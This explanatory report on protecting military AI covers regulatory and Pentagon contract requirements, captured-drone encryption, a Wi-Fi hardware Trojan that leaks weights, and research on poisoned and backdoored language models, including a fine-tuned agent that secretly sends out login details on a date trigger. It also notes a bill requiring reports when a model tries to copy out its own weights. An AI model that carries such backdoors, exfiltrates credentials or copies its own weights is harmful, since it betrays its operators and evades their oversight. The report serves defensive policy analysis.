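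They don't recommend any one option for all circumstances. Somebody who expects AI to cause catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear accident should accept the burden of the first, while somebody less worried might prefer industry certification or cooperation. If the main worry is theft by a state, the voluntary options look weak, because they rely on the same market incentives that cause the problem. Selling to the government is a stronger incentive, but it doesn't affect developers that can do without federal customers.

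### How would anyone check?

A legal requirement achieves little if nobody can tell whether companies meet it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records. Regulators check compliance through inspections, companies' own declarations, compulsory reports with spot checks, and automated monitoring.

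The nuclear system gives the regulator the strongest position. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to operate a reactor, and must have certain safeguards in place to get one. A similar system for AI could require approval before a developer trained or used a model above some level of risk. Deciding which models to include would be difficult, because a dangerous model is harder to define than a reactor.

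Chemical plants had to meet 18 standards that specified the result and left the method to the company. This approach suits an industry with many kinds of site, and would also suit AI companies, whose systems differ and change quickly. But the government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some companies found it no longer relevant. Guidance that old would be of little use to AI companies, because attackers' abilities can change within a year. The law behind the standards expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

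Enforcement of medical privacy rules suffered because the regulator had too few people. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30%, to just 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Government inspectors found in 2024 that the regulator's audits were too narrow to assess how well hospitals and insurers protected electronic records. An AI regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, so 60 people might be plenty, but it would be harder to find 60 who understood both AI data centres and foreign intelligence services, and to pay them enough to stay.

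Private checks can fail as well. Companies that handle payment cards must pass security scans, but researchers found that some scanning tools missed known flaws, and some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. Federal agencies tired of waiting for approved cloud services sometimes used unapproved ones. A slow certification system for AI could likewise lead officials who want the newest model to use an uncertified one.

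Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not work out which system produced the best security, because there was too little public data on how well the regulated companies performed. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

The process sketched for the strictest of the four arrangements starts with a developer registering its model and assessing its own security. The regulator puts the model in a risk tier, reviews the developer's security plan and inspects the site. Audits and quarterly reports follow, government hackers try to break in, and employees who report problems get legal protection. A developer that fails may have to fix the faults, pay a fine or suspend operations.

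The break-in tests would probably be the most informative part, but passing them is limited evidence of security. A badly protected company with a 40% chance of surviving one test has a 6.4% chance of surviving three independent ones, so repeated testing can expose weak security fairly quickly. It is much less informative about the highest level, because no regulator could afford a test on the scale of an OC5 operation. To certify SL5, inspectors would have to rely mainly on examining the design, the hardware and the people, and then estimate how a much larger attack would go.

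## What protections are proposed for military AI?

As a customer of AI companies, the Pentagon can demand better security from them without a new regulator. It can write requirements into its contracts and keep a model off its networks until the supplier has met them. In December 2025 Congress ordered it to use these powers more for AI, but outsiders can see little of the result so far.

### From the company to the classified network

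The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels according to how sensitive their data is. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

| Impact level | Data | Main conditions |
|---:|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk information | Commercial cloud with a basic government approval |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Connection through the Pentagon's own gateways |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Servers separate from those of non-government customers |
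| 6 | Information up to Secret | Classified network, staff with security clearances |

The Pentagon's published requirements stop at level 6. Officials and companies generally use "level 7" for Top Secret and more restricted work.

A defence agency first reviews the cloud service. An authorising official then decides whether a particular system may run on it. The official's staff work out how much harm a breach would do, choose security controls to match, and check that the controls work. The official then accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation to operate, which does not guarantee that the system is safe against every attacker.

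Suppose a company wants to offer a language model to analysts on a Secret network, and the weights take up one terabyte. Its engineers choose a tested version, encrypt it and add a digital signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Cleared staff then bring the file in on an encrypted drive or through a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes a little over two hours. Staff on the other side check the signature and scan the package for malicious code, but the scan can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor, a problem the next section covers.

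Government testers then try the model on classified tasks that the company may never see. Once an official has authorised the model, an analyst can log in and ask it to summarise intelligence reports. The software that retrieves the reports has to check the analyst's clearance and need-to-know, because the model cannot reliably withhold information it has been given.

The questions and answers stay on the classified network, which makes the model harder to fix. If it keeps misreading one type of report, the company's engineers can't look at the logs unless they have clearances. Someone has to reproduce the fault with unclassified text, and the corrected version must then go through the transfer and tests again. If each new version takes six weeks to get through, analysts will always be using a version at least six weeks behind the public's, and security fixes will arrive late too.

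Section 6603 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires policies for testing publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the policies should cover common uses such as machine translation and recognising objects in images.

### Who holds the key?

The developer can keep control of the key that decrypts the weights, or leave it with the cloud company or the government. If the developer keeps it and confidential computing works as intended, a dishonest administrator at the data centre gets only an encrypted file. But the developer could then refuse to release the key and shut the model down in the middle of an operation.

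A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, seems to bar a supplier from holding the only key to a national security AI system. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable it or materially modify it, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. Read literally, this would require the government to keep its own copy of the key, and the developer would have to trust the government not to misuse it.

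The memorandum came a few months after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). It also directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up the adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors. Having several models makes an armed force less dependent on any one company but gives it more sets of weights to guard.

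### Four orders from Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Four sections of the fiscal 2026 version, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal directly with securing or assessing AI.

| Section | Duty | Deadline | Delivered by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy for the whole Pentagon, and a review of current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026; report on the review by 31 August 2026 | Unclear |
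| 1513 | Security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys | None for the framework; progress update by 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| 1533 | Standard way to assess AI models | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 | Unclear for the team; the rest is not yet due |
| 6601 | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage by states | None | Unclear |

The Pentagon may have met all the deadlines that have passed. The law requires it to report to committees of Congress, not to the public, and allows the NSA to issue its guidance in classified form.

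*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) covers the AI systems that the Pentagon itself uses. The policy must address threats including tampering, data leaks, model extraction, supply-chain attacks, and model files that run hidden code when opened. The review must also cover AI software that staff use without permission. But the section gives little detail on particular defences, so the Pentagon could comply with either strict rules or vague ones.

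A Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026 already forbids staff to put non-public information into AI services unless the services run on the Pentagon's own systems and have its approval (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Suppliers of approved services must promise not to share prompts or train outside models on them. Programmers must also record which models and versions they used, so that the Pentagon can trace the affected software if a model turns out to be compromised.

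Section 1512 also calls for staff training. In November, a senior official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). That may help, although staff can learn to use AI without learning to protect it.

### Security requirements for suppliers

Section 1513 is the most important of the four for model weights because it explicitly covers them. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework to cover the weights, source code, training methods and training data of any AI system that the Pentagon acquires. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to require companies that develop, run, store or host these systems to follow the framework.

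The strictest requirements would apply to the most capable systems, which foreign hackers are most likely to want. Contractors would have to protect these about as well as the government protects its national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. This standard is probably closer to RAND's upper security levels than to what most contractors do now.

Congress wants the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors. The first of CMMC's three levels has 15 basic requirements, and companies assess their own compliance. The second has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which are also part of RAND's SL3. It often calls for an outside assessor. The third adds 24 requirements to protect against more advanced attackers. All three levels protect government information on contractors' computers,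 but none of them limits how many people may have access to a set of weights or how quickly data may leave the server that runs them.

CMMC is also a discouraging precedent. It began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon didn't finish it until autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). Many contractors were still unprepared then. At that pace, AI suppliers would get their final requirements around the end of 2031.

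In July 2026 the Pentagon halted the next phase of CMMC, probably in part because companies were struggling with the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. In September it was studying contractors' comments before reforming the scheme, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The Pentagon therefore has to extend the scheme while it is still working on those reforms.

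Small suppliers have good reason to complain about the cost of certification. A $100,000 certification would be 5% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $2 million, but only 0.005% for one that earns $2 billion. Some small companies would stop working for the Pentagon, leaving it more dependent on large ones.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to fit its rules to what each company does. A company that labels drone footage shouldn't need the same defences as one that hosts a frontier model. But the labelled footage could reveal more to an enemy than the model, so applying light rules to every small supplier would be a mistake.

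### Assessing models and guarding against states

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The standard would cover security, along with performance, documentation and ethics. The team can also use assessments by other government agencies, which could save suppliers from repeating tests.

The compulsory assessments apply only to "major" systems. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), these are systems that have at least 500 users a year and could cause serious harm if they failed or were breached. Systems still in research or testing are excluded. A targeting model with 40 users would therefore not require an assessment, however much damage its theft could do. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems may have few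 users, and that the section leaves some central terms, such as "governance structures", undefined.

They also think the timetable is too slow. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so by January 2028 the team may be assessing models that are very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

Section 6601 is the only one of the four written specifically to counter nation-states. It requires the NSA to identify weaknesses particular to advanced AI, work out which parts of the supply chain would help an adversary most, and suggest ways to detect and recover from attacks (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025)). The agency's AI Security Center, which Lawfare notes had gained a legal basis the year before, is responsible for this work. Companies can choose whether to cooperate with the NSA, and the section doesn't require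 them to follow its guidance. The Pentagon could make the guidance binding on contractors by copying it into the contract requirements under section 1513.

### Reporting a stolen model

None of these sections sets a deadline for a company to tell the Pentagon that somebody has stolen its weights. Senate bill S.4656, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, would do so. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), every company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon would have to report certain incidents:

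- theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself to copy them out
- attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information about a model
- compromised suppliers
- altered or poisoned data, weights or safety filters.

The company would have 72 hours from discovery to make a first report on any of these, and seven days for a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress would hear of a theft within about ten days of its discovery, though discovering it could take years.

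The bill would require victims to report theft even when they would prefer to keep it quiet, which would help with the lack of known cases. But it covers only large models that the Secretary of Defense designates, so the maker of a small targeting model for drones might not have to report a theft. The reports would also be a security risk, because they would describe weaknesses that companies may not have fixed yet and would go to at least six offices. The bill requires procedures to protect the information, but a spy who gained access to the reports would have a list of places to attack.

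S.4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it or put its text into another bill before then. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), in October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

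The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 takes a broader approach, creating a programme that would report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development to daily use. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier over spending levels and military action against Iran, not AI.

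Staff have been merging the House bill with the Senate committee's version since September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither house was likely to vote on the merged bill before December. Negotiators could still change or drop the AI programme.

### Equipment that an enemy can capture

A drone or vehicle often has to carry its own model because an enemy can jam the radio link to a data centre. The enemy will eventually capture some of this equipment, and guards and network rules will then no longer protect the models on it.

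Encryption protects a model best when the machine is off. The ground crew can load the key into memory that is erased when power is lost, so a drone that crashes and loses power contains only an encrypted file. But a one-second power failure in flight would also erase the key, leaving the drone unable to use its model. Storing the key permanently on board solves that problem, but a captor can then look for the key. A captor who seizes the drone while it is still running can also try to tap its memory, as TEE.fail did with servers.

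Tamper response is meant to destroy the secrets before an intruder can get them. When sensors detect that someone has opened the casing, the device erases its key. Erasing the key is almost instant, while overwriting a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 26 minutes at one gigabyte per second. People don't always have that long. In 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and had to land on the island of Hainan, and the crew destroyed only some of their secret equipment and documents.

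Sensors make mistakes too. A hard landing might set one off, and a patient technician might get past it. For a fleet, the second kind of mistake is worse because every drone carries the same weights. If erasure works with probability r and the enemy captures n drones, the chance that at least one still has a readable model is

1 − rⁿ

If erasure works 95% of the time and the enemy captures 50 drones, there is a 92% chance that it fails on at least one of them. Even if erasure works 99.9% of the time, the chance is 63% after 1,000 captures. Giving each drone its own key doesn't change this, because the weights behind the keys are identical. An army that uses cheap drones in large numbers should assume that the enemy will get the model eventually.

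An army can make a captured model less useful to the enemy by deploying a small model trained for one mission. This model needs to recognise only a few kinds of target, and the general model, the training images and the lists of people or places can stay at the base. The army can also retrain the model regularly, so that the enemy is always studying an old version. However, a small model performs less well in unexpected situations, and the enemy can still learn from it which targets the army cares about and which camouflage defeats the model.

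### A chip that leaks its own model

When a drone goes missing, its owner knows that the model on it may be lost, but a model could also be stolen without the owner noticing. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a method that could copy a model from a device while its owner is using it normally. The method relies on a hardware Trojan, a hidden change made to a chip during design or manufacture.

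Wi-Fi sends data in short bursts called frames. Each frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The pattern contains 12 tones, and the Trojan uses eight of them to send one byte of the model. It weakens a tone by 15% to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. An ordinary receiver uses the pattern and then discards it, so it doesn't detect the change. The thief's receiver, which can be anywhere within Wi-Fi range, measures the tones and reassembles the weights byte by byte.

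Sending one full-sized frame and getting an acknowledgement takes about 322 microseconds, so the channel carries about 3,105 bytes per second. From this rate, the team calculated how long it would take to leak several small models once:

| Model | Size | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| LeNet-5, compressed (handwritten digits) | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5 | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n (finding objects in images) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
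| Gesture recognition | 17 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large (classifying images) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, the stolen models worked as well as the originals. With the weakest signal that still supports reliable fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in every 10,000 were wrong. That was enough to ruin all but the smallest model. The thief can correct these errors by receiving the weights nine times and taking the majority value for each bit. For the largest model, this would take almost 18 hours.

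At this rate, extracting the weights of a frontier model such as Kimi K3 would take about 16 years, but extracting a 100-megabyte model, perhaps large enough for a drone, would take nine hours.

The experiment tested the radio link more thoroughly than the Trojan. The team used two programmable radio boards. The board representing the victim's device had no room for an AI chip, so they supplied the weights from outside. They argue that a manufacturer could easily connect the chip's memory to its radio, but they did not build such a chip. They also used Wi-Fi instead of a military radio, although they expect the method to work with other systems that start each transmission with a similar pattern.

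Most of the defences described earlier would miss this attack. Encrypting stored weights doesn't help if the Trojan reads them after the chip has decrypted them. The leak wouldn't trigger an egress limit that counts bytes, because it changes the strength of a signal the device already sends and adds no data. The Trojan added about 1% to the share of the programmable chip in use, and a buyer without the original design has nothing to compare it with. Another team has trained a model that can recognise this kind of leak from recorded signals, but a new variety might get past it. The buyer's best protection is to control who designs and makes the chips, which is expensive and rules out many ordinary commercial parts.

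### How Britain and NATO do it

The UK also sets security requirements through its defence contracts. The Ministry of Defence gives each contract a cyber risk level, and the supplier has to meet the part of a defence standard that matches it. Since 2025, companies have been able to get certified at one of four levels, much as under CMMC. A separate directive from 2024, JSP 936, sets out who in the ministry is responsible for the risks of each AI system. Under the British government's general code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, developers should track and protect their models and training data, but the code is voluntary.

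The main difference between the two countries is that the US Congress has ordered a security framework for military AI that specifically covers model weights and will bind contractors, while Britain relies on general supplier security rules and internal directives. The British rules can change faster than an American law, but they give Parliament less basis for holding the ministry to account.

NATO has less power than either government. It can set rules for its own networks, and in 2025 it ordered an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for a training and analysis centre in Poland. But it can't write the contracts of 32 national defence ministries. If it gave all of them the same model, the weights would be only as secure as the least protected copy.

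### Is the security worth the delay?

The Pentagon's main objection to strict security is that it slows AI down. In a 9 January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the risks to national security. They expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed unless Congress keeps asking questions.

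There is a strong argument for deploying general models quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a new model takes a year to reach a classified network, an enemy could by then have downloaded a better one for free.

Congress is trying to shorten the approval process. Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets time limits for officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House bill for fiscal 2027 would add a framework for approving AI models quickly (MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). The Senate committee wants all the military services to follow the same approval process (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).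 A shared process could save time without weakening security if the Navy accepted tests the Army had already done.

The case for quick approval is much weaker for models that an armed force has trained on its own sensor data, since no public model can replace them. It would make sense to approve general models quickly and spend the time saved on protecting the military ones.

Approval, whether fast or slow, helps little if nobody carries out the checks. A contractor can describe an excellent access policy and still leave a copy of the weights on a forgotten server. Pentagon oversight can also fail in practice. Basumallik and colleagues warn that a committee on advanced AI, which Congress created in the same act without giving it staff or money, could become a box-checking exercise.

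Attacking a system tests its security better than reading a description of it. Section 1507 of the act bars the Pentagon from abolishing certain red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, unless it gives Congress a formal justification. The law doesn't require those teams to try to steal a contractor's model weights, but the Pentagon could add that requirement to the framework under section 1513.

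## How could military models and data be corrupted rather than stolen?

An attacker can corrupt an enemy's model to influence what the enemy does with it, rather than steal the model to learn from it. The owner of a corrupted targeting model keeps using it and may blame its mistakes on something else, such as the weather. The Stuxnet malware exploited the same kind of trust by damaging Iran's centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

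Sabotage can also stay useful for longer than theft. A stolen general-purpose model is soon out of date, while a hidden flaw can remain useful for as long as the owner uses the model and may carry over into later models that start from the same weights. But the flaw has to survive further training and testing, and the saboteur often can't check whether it has. Using the flaw may also reveal it.

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority.

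### What access an attacker needs

| Method | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The examples a model learns from | A website that the developer collects, or a job with a data supplier |
| Altered weights | The finished model | Permission to change the owner's file, or a way to make the owner download a changed copy |
| Compromised software or model file | The code that loads or runs the model | A victim who installs it |
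| Staged sensor data | The scene in front of the sensor | No access to the owner's computers |

An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data or altering its weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase in a question or a painted mark on a vehicle. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a backdoor is much harder to notice than damage that makes the model worse at everything.

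In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight AI agent to secretly send out login details while doing its job if the computer's date was in 2026. The user saw the same reply either way. A buyer who tested the agent with the date set to 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger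 phrase.

In the main comparison, larger models also got more clean text, about 20 tokens per weight. For n poisoned documents with an average of t tokens each, in a training set of D tokens, the poisoned share is

n × t / D

An attacker could poison models of every size tested with 250 documents, but 100 did not work reliably on any of them. The 250 documents, at 1,680 tokens each, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier research, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

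The team chose gibberish, a harmless test behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model was also small by current standards, with less than 0.5% as many weights as Kimi K3.

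The team also tested a more dangerous behaviour in fine-tuning, teaching Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also thinks getting documents into a training set is harder for attackers than writing enough of them. If a filter removes a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set must submit 250 / (1 − r). A filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000.

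Corrupting public data can be cheap. In joint guidance with the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the British and New Zealand cyber agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Buying enough addresses to attack one large collection effectively could cost as little as $60. According to 2023 research cited in the guidance, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages just before it released a copy of its data.

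### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour planted through poisoned pretraining data would survive later training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an unsuspecting user might supply. In a military system, the trigger might be the name of a unit or a base.

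When the trigger was present, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Models without poisoned data never issued the command. Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of about 8% per try could produce the same 92.7%. But an agent that handles thousands of requests gives the attacker many tries.

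The attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment needed. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of requests. An attacker who wants to do real damage may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor. Random testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including it.

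### Can anyone find or remove a backdoor?

Specialised scanners detect poisoned models better than random tests do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

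In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It was less reliable on eight models trained to evade it. Their weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first overall.

A scanner can also be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which did not activate the backdoor but would have helped an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

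Confirming that a backdoor has been removed is harder than finding one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, although more specialised training has weakened some of them without knowledge of the trigger. An attacker can also run a public scanner on a poisoned model and keep changing the model until it passes.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The owner can give the agent few permissions, run its commands in a restricted environment, and have a person approve dangerous ones. These measures work whatever the trigger is. They are much less useful for a surveillance model that a saboteur has trained to overlook certain missile launchers, because the model takes no action that could be blocked.

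### The fake OpenAI model

Attackers can also corrupt the software around a model without changing the model itself. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, a free OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. HiddenLayer, a security company, discovered the copy on 7 May 2026, when it was among the most popular projects on Hugging Face. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed malware that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

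The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed two simple patterns. The number of real victims is unknown.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that some of the attackers' infrastructure was linked to a campaign that spread ValleyRAT, malware that researchers attribute only to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. The link is weak evidence of who was responsible, because hackers can share or rent servers.

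The malware seems to have been designed to steal money and passwords rather than military secrets. But the same trick could work on an engineer at a defence contractor, and a stolen login might then let the attacker change training images or weights from inside the company.

### Where armed forces are exposed

An armed force that builds on a foreign open-weight model has to trust the developer, which controlled every stage of training. The developer could add a backdoor without breaking into anything, using as many poisoned examples as it liked. No major developer is publicly known to have done this, and getting caught would ruin a developer's reputation. But the experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning the model on trusted military data might not remove a backdoor. This problem applies to American models as well as Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, since American models are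 foreign to most of the world's armed forces.

An adversary could also corrupt a model through the people who label its training images. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A dishonest labeller could mark every launcher with a certain pattern on its roof as a lorry. To prevent this, the contractor can assign each image to several people at random and accept a label only if they all agree. If a fraction a of the labellers work for the enemy and k of them see each image, the enemy fully controls aᵏ of the images. With 2% of labellers dishonest and a million images, the enemy controls 20,000 images with one labeller each, 400 with two and 8 with three. Using three labellers per image instead of one roughly triples the cost.

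An enemy can also corrupt data without infiltrating anyone, by changing what the sensors see. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies put dummy landing craft in English harbours for German aircraft to photograph. Today an enemy could park decoys in the open for months, so that a model trained on the satellite images learns to recognise the decoys instead of the real equipment. The images would be genuine and their records correct. The best protection is to compare different kinds of sensor, because a plywood launcher that fools a camera may not fool a heat sensor, and to have analysts check some labels against other intelligence.

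### What a hash proves

The joint guidance recommends several measures for recording where data came from and detecting later changes. One is a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Chips calculate the same kind of fingerprint for attestation.

An air force could use these measures together for a collection of drone images. The supplier signs the collection, and the air force checks the signature and hashes when the images arrive. The air force then stores them in a database that only allows additions. If an engineer crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry with the engineer's signature. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails.

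| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one with the recorded hash | That the original was harmless, or that the recorded hash is genuine |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved this version | That the signer was honest, or that nobody stole the key |
| Provenance record | Where the data came from and who changed it | That the source was truthful |
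| Trusted storage | Nobody secretly changed the data after it arrived | That the data was sound on arrival |

The fake OpenAI model illustrates these limits. Its script fetched instructions from a public website, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the script or its hash. The part that fetched the instructions had a name suggesting that it checked file integrity.

The joint guidance also recommends monitoring a model's performance. It suggests that a gradual decline probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. Monitoring could catch clumsy poisoning, but a backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

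### Are commercial models unsuitable for military use?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models. Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of every part and who made it. Commercial language models learn from web pages of uncertain origin and from ratings by workers the military can't trace, so nobody can guarantee that the models haven't been tampered with. Attackers may also get around safeguards added later. Khlaaf and colleagues cite the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who advised against using commercial models in operations.

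Armed forces can arguably manage this risk as they manage others, since they already depend on commercial software that nobody can fully trace. The joint guidance, whose audience includes defence contractors and owners of national security systems, assumes that they can use AI if they verify their data, test their models and choose reliable suppliers. It recommends asking developers to certify that their training data contains nothing known to be compromised. The security framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 could make such measures mandatory for Pentagon suppliers.

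But the guidance supports part of the critics' case. It calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. A certificate covering only known compromised data does not rule out an undiscovered backdoor.

Building a purely military language model would also be difficult. Even the 13-billion-weight model in the poisoning study needed 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. Few armed forces are likely to have that much text of verified origin, so most would have to use web pages anyway. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

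The case for separation therefore depends on the task. A commercial model that summarises maintenance reports can do only limited harm if it has few permissions and people check its work. A backdoor in a model that identifies targets could get people killed. A target-identification model can be small, and an armed force could train it on its own images without any web text. An enemy could still stage some of what those images show.

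## Is sensitive data safer in one place or in many?

An armed force that trains models on its own images can keep those images in one large store or divide them among several smaller ones.

A single store is easier to defend. The security team has fewer copies to keep track of, can install each update once, and can watch all the traffic with the same tools. A large team also covers nights and weekends better. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, so an organisation with 50 security specialists could always have ten on duty at a single site, but only one at each site if it spread them over ten.

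But an attacker who breaks into a single store can take everything. A large collection is also worth more to a foreign intelligence service, which may assign better hackers to steal it. Records can also reveal more together than separately, as with the leave forms and fuel orders mentioned earlier. Under US rules, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that needs protection.

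### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has ten million records. It can keep them in one well-defended store with a 1% chance of a breach each year, or in ten stores of a million records each. The small stores have weaker defences, so each has a 3% chance. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a breach exposes everything in the store.

| | One store | Ten stores |
|---|---:|---:|
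| Expected number of records lost per year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 1% | 26% |
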